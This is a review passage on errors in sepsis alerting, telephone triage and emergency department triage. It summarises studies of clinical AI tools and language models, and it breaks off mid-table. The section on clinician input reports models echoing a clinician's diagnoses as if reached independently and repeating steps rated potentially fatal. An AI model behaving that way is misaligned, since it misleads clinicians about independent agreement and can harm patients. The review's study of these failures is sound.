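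*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of TREWS covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This result is encouraging, but the patients whose alerts got a quick response may have differed from the others in ways that also affected survival. The comparison also can't show whether anything the clinicians read or told each other about the alert made a difference.

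At Duke, the nurse was supposed to call about every red or black patient. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a later system in which nurses received the alert and decided whether to tell the physician. They passed on about 55% of alerts, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The researchers suggest that the tool may help nurses and physicians reach a shared understanding of the patient's risk. They also point out that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and may never see an alert that appears only when the patient's chart is open.

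Nurses probably passed on the alerts for patients who looked most ill, and those patients might have received antibiotics promptly anyway. Nurses stopped the other 45% of alerts, which spared physicians many interruptions but gave them no chance to question those alerts. A hospital would need to check what happened to the patients whose alerts nurses stopped to know whether they chose the right ones.

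### Authority and speaking up

The Duke nurses had clear instructions not to diagnose or treat sepsis. One told Sandhu and colleagues that she didn't argue when a physician wasn't worried, because the physician knew the patient and she was only looking at a computer screen. Another said it would be hard to press physicians who didn't know her for antibiotics, but that this might be different if she worked in their department.

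Deferring to the physician was reasonable when about four in five red alerts were false, but a nurse who always defers will also defer when the alert is right. Nurses might find it easier to persist if they could give a specific reason. A physician has to answer "Her breathing rate has gone from 20 to 26 in an hour" because it is about the patient, but can easily dismiss "she's red on the tablet." The interviews didn't test whether specific reasons help nurses persist.

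A triage nurse has seen the patient, so she is in a stronger position, but she may worry that colleagues will judge her if she overrides the tool and is wrong. Researchers call the absence of this worry psychological safety. The Shanghai survey, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, defines it as a nurse's sense that she can use, question, override or report concerns about the tool without blame or a bad professional evaluation. The researchers invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at the nine hospitals and analysed 162 questionnaires, all from nurses who had used the tool for at least three months.

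| Nurses' rating | Associated with | Strength of association (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fits triage work | Favourable attitude to using it | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.57) |
| Psychological safety | Favourable attitude to using it | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.51) |
| The tool's reasons are understandable | Favourable attitude to using it | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.48) |
| Favourable attitude | Intention to keep using it | 0.63 (0.53 to 0.71) |

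A strength of 0.40 means that, other ratings being equal, nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety rated the tool 0.40 standard deviations more favourably. Feeling safe to question the tool was therefore about as closely linked to liking it as understanding its reasons was.

The researchers also asked about perceived risk, meaning worries about clinical errors, unclear law and professional accountability. Among nurses with more of these worries, a favourable attitude predicted intention slightly less strongly. The confidence interval for this difference included zero, so there may be no effect.

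Psychological safety and perceived explainability were almost unrelated (0.05 on a measure where values near 1 mean two ratings can't be told apart). Nurses who understood the tool's reasons were apparently no more likely to feel safe challenging it. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital can't expect better explanations to make nurses speak up, and will have to work on how managers and physicians respond to nurses who do.

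The survey measured intention to use the tool, not behaviour such as overrides or disagreements. A nurse could plan to use the tool every day and never question it. All the ratings also came from the same people at the same time, so respondents' general mood could have produced some of the associations.

### Why agreement may not be a second opinion

When a nurse and a tool agree, the physician may feel that each has assessed the patient independently. Their agreement is less reassuring if they tend to miss the same patients.

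In an invented example, a nurse misses 15 of every 100 emergencies and a tool misses 10. The department treats a patient as urgent if either one flags the patient. If their misses are unrelated, the tool misses 10% of the 15 emergencies the nurse missed, so 1.5 of every 100 are missed by both. If the tool misses half of those 15, both miss 7.5.

| Of 100 emergencies | Misses are unrelated | Tool misses half of what the nurse misses |
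|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Missed by the nurse only | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Missed by the tool only | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Caught by both | 76.5 | 82.5 |

The nurse's accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is the tool's, but they both miss five times as many patients in the second. They also agree more often there, on 90 emergencies instead of 78. A hospital that judged a tool by how often it agreed with experienced nurses would therefore prefer the version in the second column, even though it adds less safety.

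A nurse and the tool can miss the same patients because they share the same measurements, or because the tool uses clinicians' earlier judgments and actions as inputs, as the admission model did with the nurse's own triage level. One Duke physician believed that blood cultures weighed heavily in Sepsis Watch, because a call seemed to follow about an hour after every order. The physician had been thinking about infection but hadn't been worried enough to start the full treatment. If the physician was right about the model, the order had partly triggered the call. Precautionary blood cultures for the woman with asthma might likewise raise her score and bring a second alert.

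The evidence of this is firmer for the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's score for identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, but 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. (These are probably ranking scores, on which 50% is chance. The article presents them as shares of cases, but it also reports that the model missed two thirds of cases in practice.) The model seems to have picked up signs that clinicians suspected sepsis more than signs of the illness.

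### How a clinician's opinion steers a language model

A clinician can pass an opinion to a language model just by typing it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the models' answers, using 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. They first had each model list possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. They then gave it the case again, with a clinician's list of both and an instruction to do its own analysis.

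The models shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list in 65.8% of runs before seeing it and in 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, where the clinician's ideas reappear in the model's answer as if the model had reached them independently. A physician reading the answer would see two opinions that agreed and couldn't tell that one had shaped the other.

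When an expert clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models became 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it too, though they could have done so just by copying the list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became an average of 5.4 points less likely to include it. This drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. It was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop.

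The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. When the researchers kept only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. Telling the models that the clinician was unsure also helped three of them recover the accuracy they had lost. If triage tools behave the same way, the word "possible" in "possible sepsis" affects the tool's output as well as the next doctor's interpretation.

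The study used difficult diagnostic puzzles in simulated conversations, and no model had to choose a triage level. Misleading input also did only modest harm on average, and less in many of the newer models. Still, the study supports running the tool on the patient's facts before adding anyone's impression, as a precaution. The judge-first displays described earlier keep the tool from influencing the nurse's opinion, but a department that wants two separate opinions also needs to keep the nurse's opinion from influencing the tool.

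### The tool's role and what the patient hears

The Shared CAIRE project in England compared roles for an AI tool in a consultation. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that 21 doctors held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The researchers had scripted the tool's output, and in some cases it conflicted with clinical guidance.

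| Role | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing |
| 2. Recommendation | Recommends a treatment, which the doctor accepts or replaces |
| 3. Information only | Shows relevant facts and risk figures |
| 4. Information and recommendation | Does both |
| 5. Talks to the patient and agrees a plan | Leaves the doctor to sign off the plan or arrange a consultation |
| 6. Talks to the patient first | Gives the doctor the conversation and a recommendation before the doctor sees the patient |

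Doctors generally preferred the third role. In the fifth role, every doctor chose to see the patient instead of signing off the plan. The evidence for the preference is fairly weak, because each doctor tried only three of the six roles, with a different patient each time, and the report's support is quotations, without a count. In the earlier sepsis experiment, by contrast, physicians did best with a single recommendation.

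Disagreement with the tool unsettled even experienced doctors. One kept second-guessing herself, and another lost confidence for the rest of the consultation and the next one. Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals tell clinicians explicitly that they aren't expected to defer to a tool, and that nobody should treat it as a senior colleague. If doctors who can make the final decision feel this pressure, a nurse who has to persuade someone else probably feels it more.

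Patients may also find such a disagreement unsettling. A member of the project's patient panel said that if a machine contradicted the clinician, "I'm going to lose confidence all round." Some doctors seem to have expected this reaction. One decided not to tell a patient that the tool had suggested a vaginal birth, because the suggestion went against the doctor's own assessment.

In 41 of the 53 consultations with actors playing patients, the doctor didn't mention the AI. (The report gives "disclosure" rates of 80% for diabetes and 72% for obstetrics, but the underlying counts add up to the same 41, so these must be the rates of *not* telling the patient.) Most of the actors didn't mind, though a few wondered what else the doctor had left out. Real patients might care more than the actors did.

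Lawton and colleagues would let clinicians decide when to mention a tool, with guidance and some exceptions for critical decisions. They are concerned that a disagreement could worry the patient for no benefit. But the patient can sometimes correct the tool's reason when nobody else can. If the nurse tells the woman with asthma that the tool flagged her pulse, she can reply that she has just used her inhaler eight times.

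## How errors arise and are caught in telephone triage

Hospital staff can check much of what a patient tells them by examining her, but staff on the telephone mostly can't. If the woman with asthma calls NHS 111, the handler can hear her wheeze and notice her pauses for breath, but can't measure her oxygen level or see how hard she is working to breathe. The software has even less information, because it gets only what the handler types in.

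NHS 111 triages more than 50,000 calls a day. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) gives approximate figures for where callers are sent. About 24% go straight to emergency care, 8% go to a service such as a general practice or pharmacy, and 15% get advice on looking after themselves. About 50% go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, calls them back and triages them again with different software.

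### The first minute

The handler first has to find out whether the patient needs an ambulance immediately. Callers don't always begin with the symptom that matters. A patient might start by saying that she can't sleep, and a relative calling from another town might not know how she is now. Asking to speak to the patient herself often helps, because hearing her is the closest the handler can get to examining her.

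Software that listens to the call might also catch what the dispatcher misses. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of such software on Copenhagen's emergency line in 2018 and 2019. The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the researchers randomised whether a warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, recognised 93.1% of 318 arrests with the warning and 90.5% of 336 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

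*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool that warned dispatchers of possible cardiac arrests gave no explanation of how it reached its predictions. A dispatcher couldn't tell whether a warning came from the caller's description of gasping or from a badly transcribed word. More than four in five warnings were false, and in 22 calls dispatchers failed to recognise a real arrest although the software had warned them. Showing dispatchers the phrase that triggered the warning might have helped them decide what to ask next, but the trial didn't test that.

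The warning also had little room to improve recognition. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the warning already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The researchers estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every warning, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens.

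### Choosing the protocol

The handler next identifies the main complaint, which determines the questions that follow. The woman has a wheeze and a tight chest, so more than one set of questions could apply. If the handler picks the wrong set, the call can end with the wrong recommendation even if every later answer is correct. The usual sign of this mistake is that the questions don't fit the caller's story.

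Researchers at the University of California San Diego measured this step separately in a chatbot for patients. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot, which uses 100 flowcharts of yes-or-no questions from the American Medical Association. (Becker's Hospital Review dates the full publication, in *Nature Health*, to 23 April 2026.) A search compares the patient's age, sex and opening sentence with the charts' descriptions, and a language model picks one of the ten closest. A second component determines whether each reply is a clear yes or no. A third rewords the chart's questions to make them friendlier.

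The system picked the right chart for 84.7% of 2,000 opening sentences. The right chart was among the search's top three 95.3% of the time, so the researchers suggest also showing patients those three charts. Mix-ups often happened when a sentence combined related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. In a separate test of the questions, the system handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, which included asking again when a reply was vague.

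Small error rates add up over a conversation. If the system mishandles 0.9% of replies and the errors are independent, about 7% of conversations with eight questions will contain at least one mishandled reply. Language models generated all the test sentences and replies, and real patients may be harder to understand.

### A path through a flowchart and a generated explanation

The chart determines the chatbot's recommendation, so the path through the chart explains it, as in NHS Pathways. Liu and colleagues point out that clinicians can review the exact path. Clinicians have different things to check when the explanation is a rationale written by a language model.

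| What a nurse wants to know | Path through a flowchart | Generated rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Did these facts produce the recommendation? | Yes, the recorded answers lead to it | She can't tell from the text |
| Did the tool misunderstand an answer? | She can see this if the record keeps the patient's own words | The rationale may repeat the mistake as a fact |
| Did the patient mention something that no question covered? | The path leaves it out | The rationale may include it |
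| Was this the right set of questions? | The path doesn't show why the tool chose this chart | There may be no fixed set of questions |

In some of the ChatGPT Health responses that Ramaswamy and colleagues collected, the explanation recommended one thing and the tool another. That can't happen with a flowchart, but the path through the chart begins only after a language model has chosen the chart, and language models also interpret the patient's replies. Suppose the chart asks whether the patient can speak in full sentences and she types, "If I take it slowly." If the software records a yes, the path will look sound. A reviewer would need to see her words and the chatbot's rewording of the question beside the recorded answer.

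The system cannot yet detect or recover from a wrong chart or a misread answer. If no chart fits, it tells the patient to seek medical attention, which is a sensible default.

### Questions and answers

A handler can read every question correctly and still get a misleading answer. For example, a caller may say she isn't too breathless to finish a sentence because she has just finished one, even though she paused twice for breath. Those pauses are the useful information, but the handler can't record them in a yes-or-no box.

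For *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage* (2025), Sexton, Dale and colleagues interviewed 18 patients and carers in England and seven in Northern Ireland, where a clinician usually does the only triage. People often found the non-clinical call handlers scripted and felt unable to ask questions. One man described the call as "tap, tap, tap. Now, next question." They found clinicians more natural, even when the clinicians were clearly working through questions too. One patient praised a nurse for leaving silences he could fill, because a clue might come out between the answers.

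These interviews cover how calls felt, so they can't establish whether the scripted ones produced more errors. They could have, because a caller who feels unable to add anything won't mention the eight puffs of her inhaler unless asked about them.

Software could suggest better questions without fixing their order. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, 2026) tested this with 22 Norwegian nurses who answer urgent calls. The screen showed eight suggested questions and updated them during the call. One was meant to detect a very urgent case, three followed up on topics already raised, three came from similar calls, and one was a common question. When the nurse marked a symptom as present or absent, the software added it to a structured note.

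The prototype also showed nurses a reason early enough to use it, whereas most of the explanations described so far appear after the tool has made its recommendation. If the symptoms on the screen nearly made up a dangerous combination, the software marked them in pink, then turned them red when the nurse confirmed the last one. Clicking on a symptom showed which combinations would make the case highly urgent, so the nurse could see what was missing and ask about it.

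The nurses handled 15 cases with simulated callers, first with their usual equipment and five months later with the prototype. This gave 320 pairs of calls.

| Measure | Usual equipment | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Overall medical quality (out of 10) | 6.83 | 7.16 |
| Overall communication quality (out of 10) | 7.06 | 6.97 |

The rise in medical quality was statistically significant but small, and the fall in communication quality could easily be due to chance. Triage accuracy, patient safety and call length didn't change significantly either. Nurses became worse at collecting the patient's location and at making sure the caller understood the decision and could carry it out. The prototype had fixed fields for age, sex and the caller's relationship to the patient, but apparently none for location, which may explain why nurses became worse at collecting it. Both problems matter on a real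 call, since an ambulance needs an address and a patient at home needs to know what to do.

Even the small gain may overstate the prototype's benefit. The researchers had trained the question recommender further on the same 15 cases, and the nurses had already seen every case once. No group repeated the cases without the prototype. The study also can't separate the effect of the suggested questions from that of the structured notes or the coloured warnings.

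### When the patient types the answers

Some services collect patients' accounts of their problem before staff speak to them. Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, interviewed 14 professionals and 12 patients who had used such a system in Swedish primary care. Patients answer questions in an automated chat. Staff then receive a report of symptoms, urgency and possible diagnoses, but remain responsible for deciding what care to give.

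Both groups said their trust depended on whether patients could and would describe their symptoms accurately. Patients don't always know which details a clinician needs, and one professional said some don't answer properly when a question seems irrelevant. People who had used similar systems had learned to write in keywords. Two equally ill patients could therefore produce quite different reports, and a doctor who saw only the reports might think one patient was sicker.

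Professionals also judged the system by their own clinical experience, and both groups thought professional skill protected against inaccurate information. That protection depends on someone noticing that a report is incomplete. The patients in the study had problems such as coughs, rashes and insect bites, so the interviews provide little evidence of how often staff would notice that a danger sign was missing from a report. Managers had also suggested which professionals to interview.

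*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, July 2026) is the protocol for a national evaluation of these tools in England. The researchers describe NHS 111 as using fixed algorithms, while some newer tools, particularly in general practice, combine machine learning with clinical rules. For now, a person reviews the final decision. The researchers think there is limited evidence on AI triage at a patient's first contact with the health service. Their evaluation will look at how staff use the tools and how the NHS should monitor them. The protocol reports no results, and the researchers expect to finish by the end of January 2027.

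According to the protocol, some tools base their recommendations on the service's capacity as well as the patient's request and medical record. A recommendation to visit a clinic tomorrow might partly reflect a shortage of appointments today. If the explanation listed only symptoms, the nurse reviewing it would have no way to know that the shortage had affected the recommendation.

### The recommended pathway, override and transfer

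A call handler may feel that the software's recommendation is wrong without being able to say why. What the handler can do then depends on the service's rules. Christiansen, Zoch-Lesniak and colleagues (2026), in *Telephone triage in urgent unscheduled primary care in 16 European countries*, surveyed experts and found that non-clinical call-takers usually have to use decision software and work under a physician's supervision. Call-takers, clinical or not, can often overrule the software, though some are allowed to do so only to choose a more urgent level.

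That one-way rule makes sense for staff without clinical training. It lets a handler act on the sound of a patient's breathing but stops them from persuading a patient not to have an ambulance. It also leads to more over-triage, which someone else then has to sort out.

In England, a clinician does much of that sorting after a transfer, which brings its own risks. The patient's condition can change while she waits for a call-back. One woman told Sexton, Dale and colleagues that a nurse had referred her to the ambulance service, which sent her back to NHS 111. She later needed hospital admission.

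Patients also complained about having to tell their story again. The repetition is annoying, but it is one of the system's better ways of catching errors. If the handler has wrongly recorded that the woman can finish a sentence, a nurse who works only from the record will repeat the mistake, while one who asks her to describe her breathing may notice it.

### How often clinicians changed the first level

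Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, compared the first and second urgency levels in 98,946 calls from April 2019 to October 2020. The second level was less urgent in 74% of calls, the same in 15% and more urgent in 12%.

Some of the changes were large. Of the 36,424 calls first rated "care within 1 hour", clinicians downgraded 92% and moved 17% to self-care or no urgency. They upgraded 9% of the calls first rated "care within 24 hours" to an emergency or to care within two hours. Calls about chest pain and breathlessness had the highest odds of an upgrade, so a clinician's second look is especially worth having for the woman with asthma.

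Clinicians using the same software also differed from one another. The middle half were fairly consistent, downgrading between 69% and 79% of their calls. But after adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and symptoms, the clinicians most likely to upgrade a call had about five times the odds of doing so compared with those least likely to.

### What happened to the patients

Sexton and colleagues (2025) linked these calls to hospital records and found that 21% of patients went to an emergency department, were admitted to hospital, or both, within 24 hours of the clinician's triage.

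They used sensitivity to measure safety and specificity to measure accuracy, or efficiency. The outcome to catch was an emergency department visit or an admission, not critical illness. They counted patients as urgent if their triage level was at or above a chosen cutoff, such as care within six hours.

| | Handler's level | Clinician's level |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within 2 hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
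| Share of those patients who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Specificity for emergency department visits, care within 1 hour | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Sensitivity for emergency department visits, care within 6 hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity for hospital admission, care within 6 hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |

Going by the levels they assigned, the handlers caught more of the patients who later went to hospital, but the clinicians raised far fewer false alarms. This is the usual trade-off between under-triage, which was more common among the clinicians, and over-triage, which was more common among the handlers.

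The researchers also looked for potential under-triage by clinicians. A call counted if the clinician had chosen a level less urgent than "within 6 hours" and the patient was then either admitted or rated as needing immediate or very urgent care in the emergency department. This happened in 1,725 calls, or 1.7%. When admission was the test, the odds of potential under-triage were 1.71 times as high for calls between midnight and six in the morning as for afternoon calls, and 1.66 times as high for calls of up to five minutes as for those of 10 to 15 minutes.

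Clinicians may have skipped questions in the short calls, as Sexton and colleagues suggest, or ended those calls quickly because the problem sounded minor. The odds varied much more between clinicians, with a 16-fold range across the middle 95% of them. A service that wants to reduce under-triage should probably look at its staff's training and workload before changing the software.

### Why a downgrade does not prove the first level wrong

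A first level of "within 1 hour" often means only that the handler's questions couldn't rule out something dangerous. Suppose 100 callers give the same answers as the woman with asthma, and four of them will need hospital treatment by morning. If nothing in the answers separates those four from the rest, an urgent level may be right for all 100. A nurse who then asks about inhaler use and listens to each caller's breathing might safely downgrade 90 of them, even though the handler made no mistake.

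The error may also be the clinician's. Emergency departments rated 3,003 of the patients in the 2025 study as needing immediate or very urgent care. Handlers had rated 159 of them less urgent than "within 6 hours", while clinicians had rated 493 that way, so clinicians must have moved at least 334 of these patients from an urgent level to a non-urgent one. Handlers had rated 53% of the 3,003 as needing care within an hour, compared with only 23% for clinicians.

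Hospital visits are an unfair test of the first level because patients act on the last advice they hear. If a handler chooses "within 1 hour" and a nurse then persuades the patient to stay at home, the lack of a visit counts against the handler. If the nurse sends the patient to the emergency department, the visit counts in the nurse's favour, whether or not it was necessary. Some of the clinicians' apparent accuracy must come from this. Admission is a better test because patients can't arrange it alone. By that measure, the clinicians' urgent ratings were still right about twice as often as the handlers' (18.0% against 9.2%).

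The scales also exaggerate the downgrades, because a call rated "within 1 hour" could move up by only one level but down by five. The two steps used different software, and the researchers had to match the levels by hand. Symptoms may also have eased while the patient waited for the call-back.

For similar reasons, a later admission doesn't prove that the clinician chose the wrong level. Sexton and colleagues note that patients may have got worse after the call, come to hospital with a different problem, or seen another clinician first, as intended. Of the patients who counted as potentially under-triaged because of an admission, 63% left hospital within a day, and a few of those admissions were planned. The urgency rating in the emergency department is also one person's judgement. The 1.7% is more useful as a list of calls worth listening to again, and an investigation after harm would also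 begin by listening to the call.

The figures also exclude NHS 111 callers whom handlers sent straight to emergency care, and they include few of those given self-care advice. Handlers' worst mistakes may be in the self-care group, because no clinician calls those patients back. Sexton and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 11% of patients given self-care advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and staff there judged most of those cases urgent.

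### Safety-netting and the second call

When a nurse advises the woman to wait until morning, the nurse is relying on her to notice if the advice stops being right. An instruction such as "Go to the emergency department if the inhaler stops helping or you can't finish a sentence" gives her specific signs to check, whereas "Call back if you get worse" leaves her to decide what counts as worse.

Even good instructions can fail, because the caller may fall asleep, be reluctant to bother anyone at night, or have no way to get to hospital. Asking her to repeat the plan and say who could drive her would reveal some of these problems while she is still on the line. The Norwegian nurses handled this part of the call less well when they had an extra screen to manage.

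Reassurance also affects what patients do next. One woman told Sexton, Dale and colleagues that she felt calm enough to stay at home after a nurse went through her worries thoroughly and told her which changes meant she should go to hospital. That is a good result if the nurse was right, but otherwise the same calm could delay her next call. Specific warning signs therefore matter most when patients feel reassured.

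A second call is new evidence, because it means the first plan hasn't worked. The next handler needs to know that the patient has called before, what advice they got and why. If the questions start again from the beginning, the software may reach the same recommendation from the same answers, even though a second call at two in the morning should affect the recommendation.

Little research has examined how clinicians give safety-netting advice or whether patients follow it. The call records in the 2023 study didn't include what clinicians told patients to do if they got worse. A woman who calls and then goes to hospital at two in the morning may be following the nurse's instructions or ignoring advice to wait for the clinic. If the hospital admits her, she would count as potentially under-triaged in the linked records either way.

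## How errors arise and are caught in emergency department triage

When the woman with asthma reaches the hospital, a triage nurse can measure what the call handler could only ask about, but errors still happen. The nurse has only a few minutes with each patient, and the triage level she chooses may decide how long the patient waits, even if the patient's condition changes an hour later.

### Arrival and the first assessment

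The first delay comes before triage. According to *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, the gap between check-in and triage often grows at peak hours, when nurses may overlook the most urgent patients. The woman has no urgency level or recorded vital signs until a nurse sees her, so no software can flag her before then. Her best protection is for a receptionist or the neighbour who drove her to notice how she is breathing. If she mentions that a telephone nurse told her to visit a clinic tomorrow, her attack may sound milder than it now is.

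The triage nurse may misjudge how many resources a patient will need, which mostly moves patients between levels 3, 4 and 5. Missing that a patient could deteriorate is more dangerous, because someone who belongs at level 2 then waits at level 3. A correct explanation for one sign can contribute to this mistake. The woman's pulse of 112 may well come from her reliever inhaler, but a nurse who dismisses the pulse for that reason may not ask why the woman has needed eight doses.

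Nurses make these errors more often with some patients than with others. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) notes that nurses were 41% more likely to under-triage Black men than White women in the Californian records that Sax and colleagues analysed. HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) reports a similar study by Hoffmann and colleagues in 15 American emergency departments. Of 74,564 visits, nurses triaged 34.4% appropriately, over-triaged 57.1% and under-triaged 8.5%. The odds of under-triage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children as for non-Hispanic White children, and 1.31 times as high when the preferred language was Spanish rather than English. Hoffmann thinks AI might help nurses rate patients more objectively, but wants to see it tested first.

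### What the displayed reason can reveal

A list of the factors behind a risk score can expose a typing error. If the nurse enters a breathing rate of 16 instead of 26, the risk score that Levin and colleagues describe might list normal breathing as a reason for a less urgent level. A nurse who has just counted 26 breaths should find that odd. But if the software shows only the factors that raised the risk, breathing would be missing from the list, which is harder to notice.

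Language models can also use facts that the form has no box for, such as the eight puffs of the inhaler. But they rely on the words the patient and the nurse happened to use, and studies from 2026 found several ways this wording can cause errors.

### Language models and the opening complaint

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models received each conversation in stages and had to give a triage level at five points. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

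The researchers scored the models' agreement with the correct triage level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given a patient's complete record. They did worse at every stage when given the conversation, and hardly improved after the first four remarks, which contain the patient's main complaint. Removing those four remarks changed the scores for the rest of the conversation, but removing later passages made almost no difference.

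In another test, the models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a triage level. Most of the models committed a quarter or half of the way through the conversation that followed the opening complaint. The clinicians usually waited longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.295.

The models seem to have more trouble using the later evidence than finding it. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to find warning signs in the later remarks, both found more in the most urgent cases. The four open models, whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, assigned a lower probability to the correct triage level as the conversation went on. By the end, that probability was typically between about a half and a sixth of what it had been after four remarks. These two results come from different models, so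 they don't prove that any one model found the warning signs and then failed to use them.

The scores are also hard to reconcile with the earlier test in which GPT-5.2 did better than two experienced nurses on artificial triage conversations. Perhaps the conversations or instructions differed in some important way. Missing information probably doesn't explain the low scores here, since the three clinicians worked out the right level from the same text. Until someone tests these models on real conversations, hospitals shouldn't rely on either result.

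The risk for the woman with asthma is that she opens with "My asthma's playing up again" and mentions the inhaler only near the end. If the model suggests level 3 but its rationale lists the eight puffs, the nurse can see that they don't fit. A rationale that describes only a flare-up of known asthma will fit level 3, however. The nurse who heard the whole conversation might notice the omission, but a physician who reads the rationale later probably won't. A second model may not help either, because the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct level.

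### Irrelevant wording

*Sense and Sensitivity* tested whether models change their advice when a patient's text changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The researchers took medical cases from sources such as online posts and exam questions, then had GPT-4o change or remove the patient's gender, or make the text more emotional or hesitant. Ten physicians and five now fairly old models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral.

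GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient used more colourful language. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the text often made this worse. Such recommendations would increase over-triage in a crowded department.

Some of the rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two of the other models lost 13 or more. The physicians gained 0.8, but selecting cases where their majority answer was stable made a large loss unlikely. The variation among the models, whose losses ranged from 1.3 to 14.2 points, is fairer evidence than the comparison with physicians.

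A nurse couldn't tell from the rationale that a different description of the same patient might change the suggested triage level, because she sees only one description. A model might suggest level 3 for "wheezy, a bit worried" and level 2 for "terrified, can't get her breath", and give a sensible reason each time. The difference would appear only if the software ran both descriptions, or if two nurses triaged the same woman.

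### Stigmatising labels

Jarrett and colleagues tested how language models respond to details that can make staff take a patient less seriously. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) announced the study, and Alexander's *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Several language models chose which patient should go first. The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and asked the models again, making 221,556 comparisons in all.

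Given neutral clinical information, the models picked the right patient well above chance. Describing that patient as a frequent user of the emergency department made the models switch to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

These percentages may overstate the labels' overall harm. If a label lowers a patient's priority, adding it to the sicker patient can only do harm. In practice, some patients with the label will be the less ill of the two, and lowering their priority would then be right. The comparison of wording is more convincing because the researchers changed only how they expressed the same idea. Stigmatising wording caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes than neutral wording.

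Models could therefore treat groups of patients unequally without responding to race. Researchers in Chicago searched nearly 40,000 clinical notes for words such as "angry" and "noncompliant", according to HealthDay's *AI Reveals Negative Labels in Medical Records for Sickle Cell Patients* (2026). The researchers found such words in 15% of notes about patients with sickle cell disease, most of whom are Black, and in 7% of notes about Black patients in general. Jarrett and colleagues' main results concern different labels, but a model that reacts to one kind of dismissive language might well react to another.

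A rationale might reveal the label's influence by including a phrase such as "frequent attender with similar episodes". The nurse could object that repeated emergency visits for asthma are a warning sign. But staff often share the same stigma, so she might also find the reason convincing. If the rationale cites only the woman's vital signs, the nurse cannot tell that the label mattered. Alexander reports that the researchers want hospitals to test a tool on past patients whose outcomes they know, to see whether such details change its recommendations.

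### A triage tool in live use

Most of this research used written cases. The best evidence from live use comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), in which Taylor and colleagues studied the same risk score that Levin and colleagues describe. Three departments in the north-eastern United States introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each site introduced it with the 180 days after.

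*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) describes how the nurse saw the tool's suggested level and plain-language reason, recorded whether she agreed, and assigned her own level. The counts below are from Levin and colleagues, and the top row was calculated by subtraction.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
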